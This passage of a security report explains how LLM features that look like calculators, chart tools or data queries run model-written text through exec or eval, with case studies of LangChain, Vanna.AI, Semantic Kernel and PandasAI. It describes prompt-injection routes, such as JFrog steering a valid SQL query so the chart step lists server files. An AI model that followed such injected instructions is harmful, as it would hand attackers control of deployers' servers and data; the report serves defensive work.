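# Hidden code execution in language model features that are not sold as agents

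## How text from a language model becomes running code

Hidden code execution is a flaw in some software built on large language models. A feature appears to return only an answer, a chart or a search result, but to produce it, the software runs the model's text as a program. Anyone who can influence that text can then influence what the computer does, and the people who installed the feature may not know that it runs code. Since 2023, researchers and software maintainers have published a series of such cases, in features as ordinary as a calculator and a search by city.

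A large language model takes a text prompt and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative AI Models*, a guide for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, that the output may be prose, a table or program code. The model produces all of these in the same way, and a Python program in a reply is only text until other software runs it. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the same division of labour, in which the model outputs a request and either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation.

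The danger depends on the surrounding program, the ordinary software that sends the prompt and receives the reply. That program can display the reply or store it. It can also parse the reply, picking out pieces such as a date or a column name, and pass them to code that a developer wrote in advance, or it can run the reply itself as code.

These uses can overlap, because a second program may interpret what the first one only displayed or stored. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, gives the example of a web browser that runs JavaScript contained in a model's reply. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of 105 studies, add that other software often processes model output automatically. An attacker can therefore get harmful code into the program by getting the model to write it,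 instead of inserting it directly.

### exec, eval and the path that leads to them

Most of the published cases involve Python, the language of much AI software. Python has two built-in functions that run text. `exec` takes a string and runs it as a series of statements. `eval` takes a single expression and returns its value. In an example from the Python documentation, x is 1 and `eval('x+1')` returns 2. Limiting `eval` to one expression gives little protection, because an expression can call functions, including functions that open files or start other programs. By default, code run by either function can use the variables and modules available to the code that called it. For strings that should hold only plain values, such as numbers or lists, Python has a safer function, `ast.literal_eval`.

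The documentation for `exec` now includes a warning that the function runs arbitrary code and that user-supplied input may create security holes. In May 2024, the GitHub user DanielRuf (2024) filed an issue because neither function's entry had a warning, and said the issue was prompted by a blog post about code injection caused by generative AI.

Security researchers describe such a flaw as a route through a program from a source, where untrusted text enters, to a sink, the operation where that text can do harm. In these cases the sink is usually a call to `exec` or `eval`. The execution path is the chain of function calls by which a model's text ends up running as code. This path is hidden when the feature's name, interface or main documentation would not lead a user to expect it. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*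 that older attacks run from the attacker's input through the program's logic to the sink, and that the language model is a new link in that chain. They use the term "LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability" for a flaw that an attacker can exploit only through a model.

Text from a language model often becomes running code inside a library, a package of ready-made code that developers install and call from their own programs. A developer may write one line asking the library for a chart, and the library then calls `exec` several functions deeper, in a file the developer has never opened.

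### One bar chart, two designs

Suppose a company keeps a table of orders and offers its staff a feature that draws charts from it. Someone types a request for a bar chart of sales by month.

In design A, the model receives the request and the names of the table's columns, and it returns a short description:

```
chart: bar
horizontal axis: month
vertical axis: sales
```

Code the developer wrote beforehand reads these three values. It checks the chart type against an allowlist, which permits only the values named on it. (A blocklist permits everything except the values named on it.) The code then checks that the table has columns called "month" and "sales", adds up the sales for each month and draws the bars.

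In design B, the model returns a program:

```python
monthly = orders.groupby("month")["sales"].sum()
monthly.plot(kind="bar")
```

The application passes these two lines to `exec`, and the bars appear.

Both designs produce the same chart, so a tester who asked ordinary questions could not tell which one the feature used. When the model's reply is bad, design A produces the wrong chart or an error message, because the developer's code can only draw charts from columns that exist. In design B, the reply can contain any Python, including code that deletes the orders table or sends it to a stranger's server, and `exec` runs that code with the same permissions as the application. If an outsider can get such code into the reply, the feature is vulnerable to remote code execution, a flaw that lets someone run code of their choice on a machine they do not control.

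Design B is still attractive because the model can write code for requests the developer did not foresee. If a user wants a trend line over a logarithmic axis, for example, design A may not be able to draw it until somebody writes more code. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems before they go into production, counts the use of `exec` and `eval` on model output among the most serious problems it keeps finding. Design B's flexibility probably explains much of this pattern. Developers may use these functions to generate plots, and sometimes extend them to calculations, database queries and data analysis. Vanna.AI, a library that answers questions about databases, drew its charts this way.

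NVIDIA's remedy is in effect design A, in which the application reads the reply for what the user wants and maps that to a fixed set of permitted functions. If an application must run generated code, NVIDIA recommends running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can read, change or contact.

### Why instructions in the prompt do not secure design B

A developer who already has design B might try an easier fix and add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to write only code that draws charts and never to touch any files. The model will usually produce code that complies. But a prompt is one long sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes, so the model receives the developer's instructions in the same sequence as the user's question, the column names and perhaps a few sample rows from the table.

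Language models have no internal separation between instructions and data, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat the line as an instruction, although the developer supplied the CV as data. Text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions is called a prompt injection. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the system, and indirect if it arrives in something the model reads, such as the CV.

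David C's title makes a comparison with an older attack, in which someone types a fragment of a database query into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can reliably prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which send the query and the user's values separately so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. A prompt has no equivalent separate channel for data.

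Developers can mark outside text as data, model makers can train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, and detectors can flag suspicious wording, but these defences are partial. David C accepts that they make attacks harder but objects to treating them as a barrier. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries eliminate the database attack. That is a forecast, not a proof, and models may well become more resistant. But greater resistance would not be enough for design B, because an attacker can rephrase an attempt as often as the system allows, and a single success runs code. David C therefore emphasises deterministic safeguards, which are rules in ordinary software, rather than instructions in the prompt, that restrict what the system can do whatever the model writes. The fixed drawing code of design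 A is one example.

### Who can influence the text

The user is the most obvious person who might trick the software into running code. This hardly matters on a personal laptop, where the user can already run any code they like. It matters a great deal when the software runs on a company's server, because the user can then run programs on that server by typing into a box meant for chart requests.

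Anyone whose text ends up in the prompt can also influence what the model writes. That might be someone who wrote a document or a web page, or a customer whose entry in the "delivery notes" field was saved in the orders table. They don't need access to the chart feature, because an employee with no bad intentions can set off the attack by asking for a chart.

Generated code can also do damage without an attacker, because models choose their words partly at random and make mistakes. For example, a program meant to tidy up dates might overwrite the orders table, which does the same damage as a deliberate attack that overwrites it. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* covers this risk alongside prompt injection. For both, it recommends a trust boundary directly after the model's reply, so that the software receiving it treats every reply as potentially untrustworthy.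 OWASP similarly advises treating the model like any other user and checking its output before passing it on.

### Agents and single-answer features

Much of the public discussion of these risks concerns agents, which are systems that work through a task in steps, using tools that a developer has openly given them. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains the mechanism. The developer describes the available functions to the model, such as one that looks up the weather. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model replies with the name of that function and the argument "Paris". The application runs the function and sends the result back to the model, which either answers the user or requests another call. This can repeat as many times as the task requires. Anthropic distinguishes tools that run in the developer's application from tools, such as its web search, that run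 on Anthropic's machines.

Someone who installs an agent expects it to act and can ask for a list of its tools. Someone who asks a single-answer feature for a chart sees only the chart, with no notice that the feature may run code. But whether a system has a sink does not depend on how many steps it takes. Design B calls the model once and runs the reply once, and it is as exposed as an agent that runs generated code continually. It may be more exposed in practice if its developers did not think to add the isolation and permission requests they would have given an agent.

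Some products do not fit this division neatly, because the feature at fault looks like plain lookup or parsing but sits inside an agent framework (a library for building agents). Microsoft (2026) described one such case in its own framework, Semantic Kernel. Its researchers demonstrated the flaw with a small hotel finder in which the model supplied a city name to a search function. Although this looks like design A, with a fixed function and one short value, the framework's default filter inserted the city name into a line of Python and passed that line to `eval`, so a value from the model could become code. Ma and colleagues cite a related flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, in the component that parses the model's tool calls. A structured reply is therefore safe only if the code that receives its values treats them as data and does not execute them.

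The Semantic Kernel flaw is listed as CVE-2026-26030. A CVE is the public identifier of a known vulnerability. The CVE Program's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10, on a severity scale from 0 to 10, partly because an attacker can reach it over a network, the attack is not complicated, and the effect on confidentiality is high. The score does not measure how many installations are at risk. According to Microsoft, the flaw affected only agents whose search function used one particular in-memory data store with its default filter, and the attacker also needed some way to influence the agent's input.

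Semantic Kernel also shows what a sandbox does and where it can fail. One of its plug-ins runs generated Python in isolated cloud containers, which have their own file system and cannot access the machine where the agent runs. Helper functions on the agent's machine move files in and out of the containers. In the version for Microsoft's .NET platform, developers had accidentally put the download helper on the list of tools that the model could call, so the model's text could determine where a file was saved on that machine. Microsoft removed the helper from the list and added a check that restricts downloads to permitted folders.

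## LangChain's maths feature: a calculator that ran Python

One of the earliest public cases is a calculator in LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models. In early 2023, this ready-made component, LLMMathChain, answered maths questions asked in ordinary words. LangChain's documentation page for the original version, *LLM Math*, shows a user asking for 13 raised to the power .3432 and getting back 2.4116004626599237.

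LangChain called this kind of component a chain, meaning a sequence of calls to a model or other software. Its introduction to the library listed agents separately, so the calculator was not an agent by LangChain's own classification.

The execution path was only partly hidden. The name and one-line interface suggest a calculator, but the first sentence of the documentation page mentions Python REPLs (interactive Python interpreters), and the example there prints the generated program along with the answer. A developer who read the page could learn that the chain ran code, but the page did not warn that the person asking the question might be able to choose that code. Someone typing questions into a finished application would probably never see the page.

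### From a question to a number

LangChain used Python because language models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic. A sample prompt in the documentation tells the model that it tends to make up "highly specific, but wrong, answers" and that it can now run code instead.

NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, the AI Red Team's 2023 account of the flaw, uses an innocent question as its example: what is the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers? (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it.) The chain inserts this question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap for the user's words, and sends the result to the model. The model replies with a short program, which might look like this:

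```python
a, b, total = 0, 1, 0
for _ in range(6):
    total += a
    a, b = b, a + b
print(total)
```

The chain extracts the program from the reply and passes it to `exec`. The program adds 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 and prints 12. The chain collects the printed text, puts "Answer:" in front of it and returns it to the user.

NVIDIA marked two trust boundaries on a diagram of these steps, the one developers expected and the real one. The real boundary lay between the model and the interpreter, because a prompt injection in the question can steer the model's reply, and the chain ran that reply without checking it. Developers had assumed that the template would restrict the model to maths, which would have made the user the only untrusted party and the model's output safe to run.

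The interpreter had full access to Python, and an attacker only needed to be able to ask a question. NVIDIA confirmed the flaw by getting the calculator to display the contents of a file. The team also found flaws in two other LangChain chains with the same structure, though neither let an attacker run Python. One chain built web requests from the model's reply, which let a user redirect the application's requests. The other built database queries from the reply, which let a user run their own database commands.

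### Public reports and the CVE

Several people found the calculator's flaw independently. According to NVIDIA, a third party first reported it publicly on 30 January 2023, in an issue on LangChain's GitHub page, and two more reports followed on 13 and 17 February. NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not dealt with it promptly.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), followed on 5 April. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10 because an attacker could exploit it over a network without an account or anyone else's help. In February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to the record an assessment that listed no known exploitation.

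The public sources disagree about which version fixed the flaw. MITRE's record covers versions "through 0.0.131", while NVIDIA says 0.0.141 fixed the exploit its team had found. Both can be right if 0.0.131 was a recent release when NVIDIA requested the CVE. The release notes collected in *Langchain*, a page from Safety, a company that tracks vulnerable Python packages, support NVIDIA's figure, because the notes for 0.0.135 to 0.0.140 list no repair to the maths chain. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In langchain* gives 0.0.132 as the patched version, perhaps because that number follows the last one in MITRE's record, and a separate entry from Safety gives 0.0.142. A team that relied on the 0.0.132 figure could have upgraded to that version and still been passing the model's programs to `exec`.

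By early April 2023, anyone planning a similar feature could have found three public reports and an official record of the flaw in this design. Developers built most of the later cases after that date, though they may not have read the record.

### Replacing Python with a numeric evaluator

An early proposed fix was to replace `exec` with `eval`. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes this history using findings from Include Security, a firm that Consumer Reports had asked to review one of its prototypes. The change stopped some of the attacks in the original report, but an expression passed to `eval` can still start other programs. Include Security judged the proposal almost as bad as the original problem, and other LangChain developers pointed out that it was not a complete fix.

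The fix LangChain adopted uses NumExpr, an existing library for fast arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. According to LangChain's *Migrating from LLMMathChain*, the chain now prompts the model for a mathematical expression, extracts it from the reply, and passes it to NumExpr. In the repaired source code, LangChain supplies only two named values, pi and e.

A numeric evaluator can do less than Python because its language contains little besides numbers, operators and mathematical functions. Cooke and Alted's *NumExpr* describes how the library translates an expression into its own op-codes, simple instructions for a small virtual machine built to do arithmetic. An expression cannot contain a loop like the one in the Fibonacci program, so the model would have to work out the six numbers itself and return something like `0+1+1+2+3+5`. This makes the calculator less capable, but its arithmetic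 instructions cannot open a file or contact a server.

NumExpr's virtual machine could only do arithmetic, but the library's *Release Notes* for version 2.8.5 disclosed that it first calls Python's `eval` on its input. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute dated 1 September 2023, records that an attacker could run code through NumExpr's evaluate function in LangChain 0.0.245. The score was again 9.8. LangChain had replaced a direct call to `exec` with a call to a library that used `eval` internally, so the repaired calculator still had an execution path, now better hidden than the original.

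The fix came in two parts, one in LangChain and one in NumExpr. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the patched release because NumExpr became an optional dependency, which LangChain no longer installs automatically. This protected people who never used the calculator. Those who did still had to install NumExpr, and the chain still sent expressions to the same function, so their safety depended on the version of NumExpr. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-39631 numexpr* (2023) lists every version before 2.8.5 as vulnerable.

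NumExpr 2.8.5 added a text filter that runs before `eval`. The filter is mostly a blocklist, and it rejects certain characters and nearly all attribute access, the Python notation for reaching the parts of an object. McLeod (2023), in *ANN*, announced version 2.8.6 on 12 September 2023 and explained that the filter had wrongly rejected variables used by pandas, a Python library for tables, and numbers in scientific notation. The new release corrected this and let users turn the filter off. Version 2.8.7 relaxed the rules further.

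It would be unfair to blame NumExpr's maintainers for most of this. They built the library for speed, and added the checks because "numerous projects" seemed to be using it on text from users. LangChain and others chose it as a security barrier, which it was not built to be.

Other restricted evaluators have failed in similar ways. In October 2023, a month after the NumExpr CVE, LangChain's experimental package gained a second maths chain, LLMSymbolicMathChain, for symbolic algebra. It passed the model's text to a function in SymPy, an algebra library, and that function used `eval`. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) also gives this flaw a score of 9.8. Publishing the first flaw did not stop the same project from building it again for the same purpose.

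JavaScript has had the same problem. The JavaScript library expr-eval was designed to evaluate mathematical expressions more safely than the language's own `eval`. More than 250 packages depend on it, including a JavaScript implementation of LangChain. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in expr-eval JavaScript library can lead to arbitrary code execution* (2025) reports that an attacker who controlled the input could introduce their own functions and use them to run system commands. The patch added an allowlist of safe functions and required developers to register any others. SimpleEval, a similar Python library, also needed a fix for an escape from its restrictions, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-32640*.

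A restricted evaluator is still much better than `exec`, because it removes most of the operations an attacker could request. But calling a library "mathematical" is weak evidence of how it works internally. A developer has to check whether it interprets expressions itself or passes them to `eval`, and whether it relies on an allowlist or only a blocklist.

### The move to langchain_experimental

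On 31 July 2023 LangChain announced a separate package for its riskier code, langchain_experimental. LangChain (2023) explained that the library had started out as highly experimental and that some of its uses raised security concerns. The company said it had moved "all components that raised CVEs" into the new package. It hoped this would make the main library more dependable and let experimental features appear faster.

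Unlike the other affected chains, the maths chain remained in LangChain's main package. Later source code still includes LLMMathChain there in its repaired form, although NVIDIA, too, wrote that the affected chains were gone from the core library.

The code that did move to the new package came with a new warning. In its introduction to the package, LangChain cautioned that parts of the code could be dangerous outside a sandbox and advised developers to talk to their security team before using it in production. It added that code without a security notice was not necessarily safe. Developers still had to work out for themselves which components ran text written by a model. The label "experimental" is also ambiguous, since a developer could easily take it to mean that a feature was unfinished or might change, not that it would execute whatever the model wrote.

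Consumer Reports had been testing a LangChain component that answered questions about its product ratings by generating and running code. A vulnerability database recommended upgrading to a patched version. Include Security read the source and found that developers had described the code as deprecated but had actually moved it to the experimental directory, where it remained fully exploitable. Confusion over which components the CVE covered made this hard to establish. Include Security also found several discussions about isolating the generated code, for instance in a container, that ended without a decision when an automated assistant closed them. Consumer Reports then reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter at all and began trying other approaches.

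The experimental package later had CVEs of its own. Safety's *langchain-experimental* lists the symbolic maths flaw, which affected versions before 0.3.1, and an earlier flaw that let attackers bypass a previous fix.

### The calculator in current releases

LangChain has since deprecated LLMMathChain, meaning it still works but developers are advised to stop using it. The company first planned to remove the class in version 1.0. According to the current reference page, LangChain's *LLMMathChain*, the class is now in langchain_classic, a package for older components, and its removal is planned for version 2.0.0. The page still describes a chain that "executes python code to do math", years after NumExpr replaced `exec`.

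LangChain now tells developers to build an agent and give it a calculator tool. Its migration guide recommends tool calling because models have been trained for it and because it reduces errors in extracting the expression from the reply. The guide does not list security as a reason, and the sample calculator still passes the model's expression to the same NumExpr function. The one real gain for developers is that the call to the evaluator is now in a short function in their own code, where a reviewer can see it, instead of inside a library class.

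Developers who want the model to write full programs for harder calculations can still use LangChain's more plainly named *Python REPL integration*. It provides a tool for running generated Python and comes with a warning that the tool can execute arbitrary code on the host machine.

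## Vanna.AI: drawing a chart by running generated Python

Vanna.AI, a Python library for questioning databases in plain English, ran generated code to draw a chart the user may not have wanted, whereas LangChain's calculator ran code to answer the user's question. When someone asks Vanna a question, a language model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and Vanna runs the query and shows the resulting table. By default it also draws a chart. In releases before version 2.0, it had the model write a Python program for the chart and passed that program to `exec`, which is almost the same as design B from the orders example.

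Developers could put Vanna in a notebook on their own machine, but also behind a web page or a Slack bot, as JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), a security company's account of the flaw, points out. In June 2024 the technology news site The Stack described the company behind Vanna as a team of three, with nearly 9,000 stars on GitHub. (A star is closer to a bookmark than to an installation, so this says little about how many servers ran it.)

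The library's main function is `ask`, which *Vanna Functions*, Vanna's reference page, describes as "Ask Vanna.AI a question and get the SQL query that answers it." The page mentions the chart further down, in a list of options, where `visualize` controls whether to "generate plotly code and display the plotly figure" (Plotly is a charting library). A careful reader could infer that something must run the generated code to produce the figure. However, the function that calls `exec` is named `get_plotly_figure`, even though the page's naming scheme uses `run_` for functions that run code and `get_` for functions that fetch data.

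### From the question to exec

The source code on the reference page shows how the library handles a question. Suppose a sales manager asks for total sales by month. `ask` passes the question to `generate_sql`, which looks up stored material that seems relevant: table definitions, documentation, and earlier questions with the queries that answered them. It combines this material and the question in a prompt, sends it to the model, and extracts the SQL from the reply. `run_sql` then sends the query to the database, which returns a table of months and totals.

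The manager now has an answer, but if `visualize` is on, `ask` also calls `generate_plotly_code`, which sends the model a second prompt, this time for Python code that charts the table. `get_plotly_figure` runs the code with `exec` and then looks for a variable named `fig`, which should hold the finished chart. `ask` reaches this step only if the developer has connected a database and the database has accepted the query.

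At the end of the listing, `ask` displays the chart if its printing option is on but never returns it to the calling program, although the documentation says it returns a figure. A developer who wanted only the table and had turned printing off would still have run a generated program after every successful query, with the resulting chart neither displayed nor returned.

### How the first reply shapes the second

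The second prompt contains the user's question, the SQL query, and the names and types of the columns in the result, but no rows. A hostile sentence saved in a "delivery notes" field therefore does not reach the chart prompt just because a query returned it. The SQL prompt has no rows either, unless the developer turns on an option that lets the model see data. In the default setup, the main threat is the person typing the question.

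That person's words reach the chart prompt twice, once in the question and once in the SQL query that the model wrote in response. A SQL query can contain ordinary text. If the manager asks about a customer called Miller & Sons, for example, the query will include that name in quotation marks. The database checks the query's syntax, but not what the quoted words mean. Vanna then copies the whole query into the second prompt, next to the developer's instructions about charts. Someone who can steer the model's first reply can therefore also steer the second, which Vanna runs as Python.

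JFrog's first attempt failed. The researchers gave `ask` an instruction unrelated to data, and the model followed it. But its reply was not SQL, so the database rejected it and `ask` stopped before the chart step. The need for a valid query was an accidental barrier, and it was weak because the query only had to be grammatically correct. The researchers then used a question that produced a valid query, and got the chart step to list the files in the application's directory.

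By default, `ask` also stores the question and its SQL query as an example when the query returns rows, and `generate_sql` may include that example in the prompt for a later, similar question. If several people share one Vanna installation, one person's text can end up in the prompt for another person's question. The descriptions of the two CVEs do not mention this way of influencing the prompt, and it would be less dependable than typing into `ask` directly.

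### The process and the sanitising step

Vanna ran the generated code in the application's own process, without a container or separate account. The call to `exec` gave the code the results table, two Plotly modules and every global name in Vanna's main source file. Those names included modules for operating-system functions and web requests, so the generated code could use both. Hiding them would have added little protection, since Python code can normally import modules itself. Some of Vanna's connection functions look for the database password in the process's environment variables, which the generated code could also read.

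Before passing the model's code to `exec`, Vanna runs a function called `_sanitize_plotly_code`. The function only deletes `fig.show()`, a command that opens the chart, presumably because Vanna displays the chart itself. Its name is misleading, because a reviewer who skims the sequence of calls will see a sanitising step where one is needed and may assume that it makes the code safe. The previous step extracts the Python from the model's reply, but if it finds no marked block of code, it passes on the entire reply.

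The same source file also contains a safe way to draw charts, design A, but Vanna used it only as an error handler. If the generated code raises an error, `get_plotly_figure` falls back on hand-written rules. It draws a scatter plot if the table has two or more numeric columns, a bar chart if it has one numeric column and a column of categories, a pie chart if it has only categories and fewer than ten of them, and otherwise a line chart.

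### What JFrog expected and what it found

JFrog's researchers had picked Vanna because they expected that connecting a language model to a database "could result in a disastrous SQL injection", and they were surprised to find a vulnerability in the charting feature. Their suspicion of SQL was reasonable, since GitLab's *CVE-2024-5753* (2024) records a separate flaw in Vanna 0.3.4 that let people without an account read files on the server through SQL. But a database has a permission system that can confine a bad query, and Vanna had nothing comparable for the generated Python.

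The chart flaw became CVE-2024-5565 on 31 May 2024. According to the record, as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2024), passing outside input to `ask` leads to remote code execution when `visualize` is on, which is the default. JFrog, which issued the record, scored the flaw at 8.1. Tong Liu found the same flaw independently and reported it through Huntr, a platform that pays for such reports. His finding became CVE-2024-5826, dated 27 June in GCVE, the same day JFrog published its article.

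INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024) gives the second record a score of 9.8, and The Stack reported a 10 for the first. JFrog's score of 8.1 rates the attack complexity as high, and changing only that rating to "low" produces 9.8. The difficulty of a prompt injection depends on the model and on how many attempts the attacker gets, so neither 8.1 nor 9.8 is a very reliable measurement.

More importantly, JFrog and INCIBE diagnose the flaw differently. JFrog's record has "prompt injection" in its title, while INCIBE's entry lists the lack of a sandbox as the root cause. Both descriptions are accurate, but a developer can reliably fix only the missing sandbox.

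The US agency CISA noted in May 2024 that a working demonstration existed, but listed no real attacks. In September 2026, EPSS, a statistical model that estimates how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited within 30 days, gave CVE-2024-5565 a probability of about 15%, higher than for roughly 97% of the vulnerabilities it covers. The Python advisory for Liu's CVE, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-562* (2026), did not appear until 29 June 2026, two years after the CVE itself, so a scanner that relied only on that series of advisories would have had no entry for it until then.

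JFrog, which also sells a code scanner, used the case to introduce a distinction between two kinds of prompt injection. An injection is isolated if the model isn't connected to anything that can act, so the damage is limited to text. It is integrated if the model's output is used to run commands or make decisions.

The distinction is useful for sorting risks, and it explains why a trick that makes a chatbot give a silly answer can let an attacker take over a server when the same model draws charts. It is less useful for finding those risks. A developer who thought of Vanna as a tool for writing SQL would have worried about the database and correctly classed the injection as integrated, but still missed the call to `exec`.

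### The hardening guide

The maintainer responded with documentation. Vanna's *Hardening Guide* explains that the default settings are meant for quickly setting up a personal assistant or proof of concept. It advises anyone who opens Vanna to other users to add a login, which the starter web interfaces lack, and to connect to the database through an account with limited rights, usually read-only. It also suggests restricting which rows each user can see.

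The guide states that the charting function, `generate_plotly_code`, can produce any Python, and it tells deployers who expose the function to use a sandbox. A read-only database account does not replace the sandbox, because it restricts only SQL, and the Python can still read files or contact other machines.

Deployers who don't want a sandbox can replace `generate_plotly_code` with a version that returns an empty string. The guide says that Vanna will then use its "deterministic defaults", meaning the handwritten charts. In the published source code, however, Vanna uses those charts only if the generated code raises an error. Running an empty string raises none, so the function returns no chart. The workaround does stop Vanna from running generated chart code, but a deployer who lost all charts might well have put the old function back. For programs that call `ask`, the simplest remedy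 is to set `visualize` to false, which the guide doesn't mention.

The maintainer has a fair case. The flaw hardly matters on a user's own laptop, and *vn.ask*, another page of Vanna's documentation, describes `ask` as a convenience for notebooks. It advises developers to call the separate functions elsewhere, though to avoid delay rather than for safety. Building a sandbox is also substantial work for a team of three. *Sandboxing AI-generated code*, in which the software company Quesma describes its own chart feature, lists risks besides malicious code, such as an endless loop or a query that downloads a huge dataset. Quesma first ran the chart code in each user's browser and later moved it to isolated environments in Amazon's cloud. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* recommends running Python, including Plotly, in the browser, since bad code then affects only the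 browser of the person who asked for it.

Vanna could be used in a notebook, but it also came with a web application, and the guide's own outline of that application includes the step that runs the Plotly code. The guide could also protect only the users who read it, and someone who installed Vanna to write SQL had no particular reason to look for advice about charts.

Vanna could have used its handwritten charts by default and let developers switch on generated ones. Notebook users would then have had to change one setting to get the old behaviour back. That seems a minor inconvenience compared with the risk of losing control of a server, and it makes the maintainer's choice hard to defend, even though the guide warns about the danger.

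Similar tools show that other choices were practical. querychat, a package for chatting with a table of data, leaves charts off unless the developer turns them on. Vizro, a dashboard library, has an AI component that runs generated chart code with `exec`, as Vanna did, but its documentation has a page about this that opens by naming the function and the danger. Developers can still misuse the feature, but they have a chance to learn about the danger first.

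### Charts in Vanna 2.0

Vanna 2.0 is a complete rewrite that is sold as an agent, so it no longer fits the category this report covers. *Migration Guide*, Vanna's instructions for moving from the old version, explains that an agent with separate tools replaces direct calls to `ask`. According to *Built-in Tools*, the chart tool takes the name of a data file, a chart type, the columns for the two axes and a title, all of which are values rather than code. A different tool, openly named `RunPythonFileTool`, now runs Python, and the documentation suggests restricting it to administrators.

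Developers choose which tools to register with the agent. The sample application on the project's GitHub page, *Vanna 2.0*, registers only the tool that runs SQL. This suggests that current Vanna runs generated Python to draw a chart only if a developer has given the agent a general ability to run Python, and that the execution path is no longer hidden.

*Built-in Tools* opens with a notice that a language model wrote the page as a placeholder and that it may be wrong. The page is probably right about which arguments the chart tool accepts, because these are easy to copy from source code. But its statement that the Python tool runs in a "sandboxed environment" needs checking before anyone relies on it.

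Teams with old code can wrap their existing Vanna object in an adapter and use it with the new agent. The migration guide lists the stored examples and the function that runs SQL among the things the adapter exposes, but it lists no chart function. The guide doesn't cover whether the new package still contains the old chart code, but the wrapped object keeps its own methods either way. The adapter doesn't help a program that still calls the old `ask` directly.

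The owner archived the GitHub repository on 29 March 2026, which made it read-only. The package index PyPI still offers version 2.0.2. The record for CVE-2024-5565 names no repaired version, so rather than wait for a patch, people who still run an old release can turn the charts off, isolate the code that draws them or move to other software.

### Describing a chart instead of programming it

The alternative to a chart program is a chart description. Vega-Lite, a widely used format for this, would express the bar chart of monthly sales roughly as follows:

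```json
{
  "mark": "bar",
  "encoding": {
    "x": {"field": "month", "type": "ordinal"},
    "y": {"aggregate": "sum", "field": "sales", "type": "quantitative"}
  }
}
```

A program that supports Vega-Lite reads this and draws a bar chart, with months along the bottom and summed sales as the bar heights. Such formats are called declarative because the text describes the chart and existing code carries out the steps to draw it. Vega-Lite has a schema, a formal list of permitted fields and values, which an application can use as an allowlist.

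*VegaChat* (2026) describes a system built this way. The model receives the user's request and the first five rows of the data, and it returns a Vega-Lite description. The system checks the description against the schema and some rules that catch valid but empty charts, and sends faulty descriptions back to the model for correction. A bad reply leads to another attempt, whereas in the old Vanna it could compromise the server.

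Like design A, declarative formats give up some flexibility. Vega-Lite provides sums, filters and grids of small charts, but a description cannot call a Python library or use a statistical method that isn't built in. Models may also handle the harder parts of a format badly. *VegaChat* found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, struggled with data transformations and with splitting a chart into panels, and added examples to the prompt to help. Stronger models probably need less help.

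How much flexibility is lost depends on the format. dsgrid's *Create visualizations* documents a comparable tool in which the model writes a Plotly description instead of Plotly code. The server runs the SQL, fills the description with the results and draws the chart in a separate frame on the web page. This keeps every chart type that Plotly's JavaScript version offers, but the model can no longer use Python to process the data between the query and the chart, so that work has to move into SQL. A trend line, for instance, is easy to compute in databases with built-in regression functions. SQLite has none, so the model must write out the formulas, and the query runs more slowly on large tables. querychat goes further and has the model write its charts in ggsql, a chart language modelled on SQL.

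A chart description is still untrusted input. A Vega-Lite description can contain short formulas for calculated columns and a web address from which to load data. An application should therefore supply the data itself, as dsgrid does, and its developers should check how the drawing software evaluates formulas, just as LangChain's developers needed to check how NumExpr does.

It also matters whether the model writes the chart description itself or writes code that produces it. Alation's *Chart Generation*, the documentation of a commercial data product, describes charts made with Altair, a Python library that produces Vega-Lite, a declarative format. The model writes a Python function that calls Altair, so Alation still has to run generated Python to produce the chart description.

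## PandasAI and LlamaIndex: answering questions about data by running generated Python

PandasAI is an open-source library from the company SinaptikAI that lets people ask questions about a table in ordinary language. It builds on pandas, a library for working with tables, and answers questions by running generated Python, whereas Vanna ran generated Python to draw a chart after a database query had produced the answer. Snyk, a company that scans software packages for vulnerabilities, counted almost 23,000 GitHub stars for PandasAI, about two and a half times as many as The Stack reported for Vanna.

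Developers give PandasAI a table and call its `chat` function with a question. The function belongs to a class named `Agent`, but it usually takes one question and returns one answer. The execution path is partly hidden because the project's PyPI description doesn't mention that PandasAI generates Python code to run until a paragraph about privacy towards the end.

### From a question to a program

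The same description has an example with a table of ten countries and their revenues. The user asks for the top five countries by sales. PandasAI puts the question and some information about the table into a prompt, and the model replies with a program. In simplified form, it might look like this:

```python
top = sales.sort_values("revenue", ascending=False).head(5)
result = ", ".join(top["country"])
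```

PandasAI runs this on the full table. The first line sorts the rows from the highest revenue to the lowest and keeps five, and the second joins the countries' names into one line of text. With the figures in the example, the result is China, the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. (The description prints Australia in fifth place, which contradicts its own table. Perhaps someone changed the figures and never reran the example.)

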